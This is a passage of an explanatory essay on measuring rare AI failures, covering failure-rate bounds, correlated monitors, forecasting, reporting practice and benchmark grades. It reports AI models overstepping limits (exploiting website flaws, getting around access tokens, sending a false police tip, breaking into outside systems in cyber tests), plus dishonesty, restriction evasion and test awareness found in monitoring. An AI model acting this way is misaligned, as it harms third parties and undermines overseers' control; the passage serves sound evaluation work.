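Here m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 prompts provide as much information as about 810 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.37%. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from earlier tests that contained failures, because the results of a test without failures are all the same.

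Safeguards also protect less when they fail in the same cases as the model they check. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases and a monitor fails in 1% of cases, multiplying the two gives a 0.01% rate of undetected mistakes. But this is valid only if the failures are independent, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the monitor fails in exactly the cases where the model makes a mistake, the rate is still 1%.

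The test prompts must also resemble real use. If 2% of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, and the model fails in 5% of those, they add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, as much as the whole bound. The missing conversations might contain a cue that triggers misaligned behaviour. The model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct either problem.

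Finally, the grader has to detect the failures. If it catches only half of them, a test that finds no failures in 3,000 prompts supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate.

### Whom the failures reach

A failure rate combines the failures of all users, so it doesn't show one person's risk. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, someone who has 1,000 conversations meets at least one failure with probability:

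1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

This holds if every conversation carries the same risk. The next table keeps the overall rate at 1 in 10,000 but concentrates the risk on fewer users. In each row, 10,000 users have 1,000 conversations each, with 1,000 failures expected in total.

| Users at risk | Failure rate in their conversations | Chance that one of them meets a failure | Expected number of people who meet one |
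|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 952 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 632 |
| 100 | 1% | over 99.99% | 100 |

When failures are concentrated, they affect fewer people but leave each of them much worse off. In the last row, 100 people experience an average of ten failures each, and everyone else experiences none. A developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell whether to look for a fault that affects everyone or for whatever those 100 people have in common.

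### How severe the failures are

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm. If safety were a fourth equal part of that score, alongside consistency, robustness and confidence, a fall in safety from 0.99 to 0.95 would lower the total by only 0.01. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a fixed limit, so that better results elsewhere cannot offset it.

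Their separate safety score combines frequency and severity, following a risk formula that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981. It improves on a plain violation rate, but its severity scale stops at 1, so leaking one customer's record and leaking a million could count equally if both are high-severity violations. Only the worst violation in each task counts. The score also doesn't show whether the violations all affected the same customer.

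Reporting average severity alongside frequency helps, but the average can mislead too. Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity violations (weight 0.25) and one high-severity violation (weight 1). The average severity is 0.33. If its developer fixes the eight minor violations, the average rises to 1, even though the agent is now safer. Reporting the number of violations at each severity level would avoid this confusion.

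Rabanser and colleagues measured safety on 26 customer-service tasks, using a language model to check for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models had much lower violation rates, and severe violations were generally rare. But a model that attempts 26 tasks five times each produces only 130 results. If none contains a severe violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate of severe violations. If the five attempts at each task always turn out alike, the bound is about 11%. The results are good evidence that the newer models commit fewer violations overall, but they cannot show that severe violations are rare enough for an agent that handles thousands of refunds a day.

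### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but an evaluator can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single attempt will almost always look safe, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.01%.

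Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger set of queries will usually contain some that are more dangerous than any in the test. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, describes how fast the highest values tend to grow. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
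2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that exceed the score) = a × score + b

4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected in use:

score = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, the score rises with n. Under this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast repeats that factor:

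| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The same line also gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. For example, ten thousand queries with an elicitation probability of 0.01% each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

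Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For older Claude models, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

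The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. These larger errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. Errors that large can still matter when a model answers billions of requests.

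Those tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or more full answers to each query and searched them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where each "query" was a different set of instructions from a company to its assistant.

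The forecasts apply only if future queries come from the same source as the test queries. People who try to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail, and the researchers did not test that. They also never forecast more than three powers of ten ahead, and going from 1,000 test prompts to ten million conversations would take four. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a developer should repeat the fit on several samples before relying on it.

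### Unintended actions on real websites

Some failures are reported as individual incidents, without a rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form, got around access tokens or fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

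On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a webpage about an unsolved homicide, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The model was working through an automated exercise in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It wrote the tip as someone who might have seen a person "matching the description", but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

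A spam filter caught the tip, so nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". (The article also lists the White House among the affected organizations, but Anthropic's report says only that the company briefed it.)

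This incident is hard to express as a rate, because a useful rate would require knowing how many pages the model did this exercise on and how many of those had a form it could submit. Pan and colleagues use incident reports without such denominators to classify causes, but refuse to calculate rates from them. The incident also shows two gaps in the measures above. The filter kept the actual harm small, but a similar tip that got through could have misled an investigation, so an evaluator should record potential as well as actual severity. Counting failures per user would also leave out the people at risk here, who were investigators and a victim's family and may never have used Claude.

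Anthropic says the model was only producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. That matters for judging the model's alignment, but the police would have received the same false tip either way. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also built tools that blocked all of the described cases in a test. Developers who build a filter around known cases should expect it to catch them, so new cases would be a better test.

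Even a very large search can miss a severe failure if it leaves out relevant tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that this search missed some tests that also had internet access. Those tests contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

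Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected a supposedly simulated network to the internet. Most of the other transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. Estimating how often Claude behaves this way in that situation requires the number of runs with the same error.

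A separate test, by the UK AI Security Institute, had a much more useful denominator. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%), and that these actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The rate therefore applies to this model on this task without safeguards, and would be far too high for ordinary use.

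### Rare signs of crisis among many users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes its estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot.

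ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares translate into:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's totals are therefore right, but they should not be added together because the groups overlap. The number of different people could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

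The share of users flagged is seven times the share of messages flagged. If every flagged user sent at least one flagged message, both figures can be correct only if the average user sent at least seven messages a week. If the average user sent 21, flagged users sent an average of about three flagged messages each. A company that reported only the share of messages would make the problem look seven times smaller than if it reported the share of users.

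OpenAI cautions that these are rough estimates. When symptoms are this rare, even a very good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. If only 0.02% of users had these symptoms and the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest, the estimate would also be 0.07%.

The figures also don't measure failures by the model. They show how many people may be in a situation where a bad answer could do serious harm. To estimate the harm, one also needs to know how often the model answers such people badly. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives OpenAI's results from automated tests of an updated GPT-5:

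| Topic | Acceptable answers before | Acceptable answers after | Reduction in bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. None of its values falls within the 65–80% reduction that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives in its summary, so that range must come from a different measurement.

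Even an improved score of 92% could leave many people with bad answers. If the model responded badly to 8% of the 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania each week, that would be about 45,000 people. This estimate is rough, because the test conversations may be harder than real ones and some people have several such conversations.

### Rates and incidents in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which are reports that accompany a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outline of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists what the company's monitoring found:

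| Behaviour | Share of completions | Most that this allows in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | below 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Giving extra permissions to helper agents | below 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% | 20 |
| Unauthorized data transfer | below 0.0002% | 20 |

An agent can produce hundreds of completions (individual model outputs) during a single task. If a task takes 500 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure during the task is 4.9%. A manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs the failure rate per task.

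The monitoring also found no overtly malicious actions and no deliberate hiding of abilities. The strength of this evidence depends on how many completions the company monitored and how many failures its monitor would have caught. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need 1.5 million completions without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.0002%.

The same card reports much higher rates from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. When evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's output in a programming task, the model acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are compatible with the tiny ones from monitoring because monitoring covers what happened in use, while the test covers what the model does once it is already in a bad situation. Readers need both rates and the denominator for each.

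Anthropic's *Risk Report* goes beyond rates and argues separately about each kind of danger. It claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely, and that expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low. The last claim is the hardest to support with tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

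A card published at release cannot include incidents that happen later or that nobody has yet discovered. Anthropic now describes some of these incidents in separate reports, such as the one on the police tip. Customers who rely on a model's card should check for later incident reports.

### Whether worst cases can compare systems

One objection to focusing on rare failures is that someone who searches hard enough can make almost any model fail. If every model has a terrible worst case, a company can't use worst cases to choose between models, but it can compare their failure rates on a common set of prompts.

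The objection is valid for comparisons, because the severity of the worst known failure depends on how hard people looked for it. In the forecasting example above, the worst of 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.01%, while the worst of 100,000 queries to the same model had one of 1.7%. A popular model that thousands of people attack will therefore look worse than an obscure one that is equally safe. Jones and colleagues add that a search designed to provoke a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice, though it can also look in the wrong place and miss cases that would.

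But comparing rare failures by ordinary failure rates takes many prompts. To reliably distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts from one that fails twice in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 230,000 prompts for each. With 3,000 prompts each, there is about a 41% chance that neither model will fail. A fairer and more efficient method gives both models the same queries and the same number of attempts, then compares their worst cases, measured by the highest elicitation probability for each.

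Navaie argues that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. This is right for a developer who wants to repair the model, since the failed cases show what to fix, but a customer choosing between two models also needs to know how often such cases occur. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can establish the failure probability of a general-purpose system, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited.

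Choosing the safer of two models also doesn't show whether either is safe enough. If one agent deletes a customer's only copy of its records once in 10,000 tasks and another does so twice, the first is safer. But at 1,000 tasks a day, it would still destroy a customer's records about once every ten days, so the company should remove its permission to delete them.

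## Reporting results and deciding when an average is enough

A reader with only an aggregate score cannot check for any of the failures described so far. The evaluator usually has the necessary data, because computing an average requires a result for each case. Evaluators can therefore improve their reports mostly by keeping those results and adding a few summaries.

### What a report should contain

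1. A file with one row per attempt, giving the case, its stratum, the output, the result, and the model and prompt versions.
2. The number of attempts per case, and the spread of per-case success rates.
3. Churn against the previous version, with gains and losses separate and the noise floor beside them.
4. The success rate in each stratum, with its interval and the stratum's share of real use.
5. A list of severe failures, each described individually.
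6. The set-up, including the date, sampling settings, tools, grader and cost.

The last item can explain large differences between scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reported scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark, for nominally the same model. The scores came from runs with different scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice.

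### A sample report

Heron 3.2 is an invented assistant that answers an insurance company's customers. It and its predecessor, Heron 3.1, each attempted 500 cases five times.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Heron 3.2 and 3.1, both with prompt version 41, November 16–18, 2026 |
| Average success rate | 86.0% (95% interval 83.4% to 88.6%) |
| Change from Heron 3.1 | +3.0 points (0.4 to 5.6) |
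| Cases with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes | 380, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 40 |
| Churn between single attempts | 15.0% (9.0% gained, 6.0% lost); noise floor 8.0% |
| Cases that fell from five successes to none | 6, marked in the case file |
| Severe failures in 2,500 attempts | Told a customer that a lapsed policy was valid (case 214); sent medical details to the wrong customer (case 377) |
| Check of the grader | People reread 100 failures and 100 passes, and overturned 4 and 1 |
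| Cost | $0.11 per attempt |

| Requests | Cases | Share of real use | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 300 | 70% | 91% (88% to 94%) | +5 points (2 to 8) |
| Claims | 150 | 28% | 84% (79% to 89%) | +2 points (−2 to 6) |
| Policies of customers who have died | 50 | 2% | 62% (50% to 74%) | −6 points (−17 to 5) |

Heron 3.2 succeeds every time on 76% of the cases and never on 8%, so retries could help with only the remaining 16%. With the noise floor subtracted, the update improved results on roughly 5% of cases and worsened them on 2%. Requests about customers who have died have the lowest success rate. That rate may have fallen since the update, but 50 cases are too few to tell. These requests make up 10% of the test but 2% of real use, so weighting by real use raises the average to 88%.

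### The case for publishing case-level results

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. One example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew this might use the system alongside radiologists instead of replacing them.

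They ask evaluators to break results down by features that affect performance and explain how they combined the scores. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label each item with them. Evaluators should then publish every recorded result, along with information about each item, so others can test for problems the original team did not consider.

Publishing results for each question can also expose faults in a benchmark. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a test of simple deduction in which a typical question states which animals fear which, then asks what one of them is afraid of. They grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore partly measured which animals each model tended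 to name, which the models' averages could not have revealed.

### How far practice has followed

Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. The analysis predates today's language models, and none of the later audits below repeats its measurement.

Researchers have since built much of what case-level reporting needs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for results, with software that converts the output of three common evaluation tools. By May 2026, its repository held over 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. An optional second file holds the prompt, output and score for each case. OpenEval, a repository from Jiang and colleagues, contains only case-level data, with over 8 million responses to 225,000 items.

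The shared format has already helped explain differences between scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the results case by case with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs used different examples from the same dataset.

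But many records lack basic details. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of 31 source formats equal weight, an average of 23% of records included the temperature and 27% included the service or platform that ran the model. When every record counts equally, only 2% include the platform, because most records come from formats that omit it.

Audits of papers find similar gaps. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sampled papers from 2024 to 2026 and examined those that used a language model as a judge to compare systems. About 70% gave the number of test items, 46% reported any uncertainty, 39% identified the judge's version, and 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. These rates are approximate, because the paper gives the number of papers behind them as 227 in one place and 92 in another. Human coders who did a check also found uncertainty reported more often, in 67% of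 papers.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 1 for full disclosure and 0 for none. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of test averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models, and only three of the 12 fully broke down failures by type. This was a pilot with one auditor, and many of the papers are several years old, so it is weak evidence about reports from 2026.

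### What averages do well

Averages need far less data than case-level results. If a system succeeds on 80% of 1,000 independent cases, one attempt at each gives an average with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Estimating an 80% success rate on one case to within ten points takes about 62 attempts, or 62,000 for all 1,000 cases.

An average that the evaluator defines in advance is also hard to cherry-pick, though a developer could still choose a flattering benchmark. A report with six measures for each of 40 strata, by contrast, contains 240 numbers, and the developer can advertise the best ones.

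An average is enough for some decisions. Suppose a company handles a million routine requests a year, and each failure costs it $2 in staff time. A system with a 92% success rate will cost it $40,000 less a year in failures than one with a 90% success rate, however the failures are distributed. Case-level results could help the company improve either system, but would not change which one it should buy.

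Benchmark scores also predict one another well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model captured most of the differences in scores. One corresponds to general ability, and the other separates benchmarks by domain, such as coding from competition mathematics.

They used this pattern to predict missing scores. With scores from only five benchmarks, their method reproduced a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions, and the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data. When they hid half of each model's scores and measured the error only on those, the median was 4.6 points. If two models' true scores on a benchmark differed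 by at least five points, the method ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a company can shortlist models without running dozens of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, since half of the predictions miss by more than 4.6 points. The predictions are also only of average scores, so they can't show which cases a model will fail. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark may still be needed even when its score is predictable, because running it can show where a model fails.

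### One grade for buyers, separate grades by hazard

A single grade can also help people who have to make a yes-or-no decision without studying the details. The industry consortium MLCommons designed its safety benchmark AILuminate partly for them. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, version 1.0 gives each system one overall grade and a separate grade for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. The grade depends on the share of responses that violate the benchmark's rules:

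| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. All grades except "Excellent" are therefore relative to other systems, not to a fixed level of safety.

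The hazard grades can show a weakness that the overall grade does not. Suppose the reference rate is 2% for every hazard and the test has the same number of prompts for each. If a system violates the rules in 1% of responses for 11 hazards and 13% for the twelfth, its overall rate is 2%, which earns a "Good". Its grade for the twelfth hazard is "Poor", because 13% is 6.5 times the reference rate. A buyer whose customers might encounter that hazard needs the separate grade.

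Ghosh and colleagues report that errors by the automatic evaluator can make a system's plausible range span more than one grade. Version 1.0 also tests only single exchanges. So a buyer should treat a small difference in grade as a reason to look at the details.

### What error bars answer

Miller's error bars show how far an average might move if the evaluator sampled another set of similar questions. They need to account for related results, such as repeated attempts at the same case. Heron 3.2's 2,500 attempts come from 500 cases, and treating them as independent would give a margin of 1.4 points instead of the correct 2.6. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one. Its reanalysis of a public comparison of models found that a third of the gaps between adjacent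 models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

An error bar on the average does not measure how much individual cases changed. Heron's gain of three points has an interval from 0.4 to 5.6, so the average probably rose. With 100 times as many cases, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but churn would still be about 15%.

Anand points out that a language model used as a judge may consistently favour some systems, and adding cases does not reduce that bias either. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect on a five-point scale was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. All 17 published improvements that Anand found for this benchmark were smaller.

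Those thresholds come from a generic scoring guide and a panel of nine judges that included one deliberately weak model and one outdated one, so they are probably too high for a good modern test. Asking the judge to choose between two answers almost eliminated the problem, but the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders.

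### Practical objections

If evaluators publish their test items, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, which contaminates the test. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives the owners of the data an advantage, while openness helps outsiders detect contamination. They are right, but detecting contamination does not make the test valid again. An evaluator can publish each case's number, stratum and results while keeping its content private. Readers can then calculate churn and the spread of success rates, but only independent auditors with access to the full file can check the grading.

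**Privacy.** Real requests can contain personal information. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use recorded conversations and paid companies to write prompts instead. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results must stay private. When they must, the evaluator can still publish counts by stratum, but should merge any groups small enough for readers to identify someone.

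**Cost.** Saving results costs little, but repeating runs can be expensive. The 5,000 attempts in Heron's report cost $550, compared with $55 for one attempt per case by the new version. An evaluator with less money could run every case twice and repeat only those where the versions differ. Using fresh attempts for the second stage prevents the selection from exaggerating the change. Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning everything in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The skilled work of labelling strata is harder to avoid.

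Developers can optimize for low churn or high consistency, just as they can for averages. A model that declines almost every question is very consistent, and a company can avoid churn by never fixing old errors. Reporting consistency alongside accuracy, and newly failed cases alongside newly fixed ones, exposes these tactics. Keeping the evaluator secret also helps. MLCommons hides the details of AILuminate's evaluator because a developer could otherwise use it as a filter and get a perfect score for a model that isn't perfectly safe. Adding new test cases regularly protects against tuning to particular items.

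### A procedure for deciding

An evaluator can decide whether an average is enough by asking four questions about each intended use, preferably before seeing any results:

1. **Who bears a failure?** If one organization bears all the failures and they cost about the same, the average measures its total loss. If they fall on different people, report results by user and stratum as well.
2. **Can gains elsewhere offset the losses?** Faster service for one customer does not compensate another whose claim the system wrongly rejects. Where gains can't offset losses, set a limit on negative flips and a minimum success rate for each important stratum.
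3. **Can someone undo a failure?** If a person reviews the output before anyone relies on it, occasional errors may be acceptable. If not, examine severe failures individually, calculate how common they could be, and remove permissions the system does not need.
4. **Does the intended use resemble the test?** If only the mix of requests differs, reweight the strata. If the test lacks a kind of request, collect new cases, because no summary of the existing ones can fill the gap.

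An average is enough when one party bears the failures, gains can offset losses, someone can undo the errors, and the test resembles actual use. A tool that suggests tags for a company's internal documents might meet all four conditions. If one condition isn't met, the evaluator can add the evidence needed to address it and still use the average to compare systems.

For Heron, the answers differ by type of request. The company could rely mainly on the average for policy questions if staff correct wrong answers before customers act on them. Staff should handle requests about customers who have died, because both versions fail on roughly a third of these, and better answers for other customers do not help the bereaved families. The company should also stop Heron from sending medical documents, since nobody can undo a disclosure to the wrong person.
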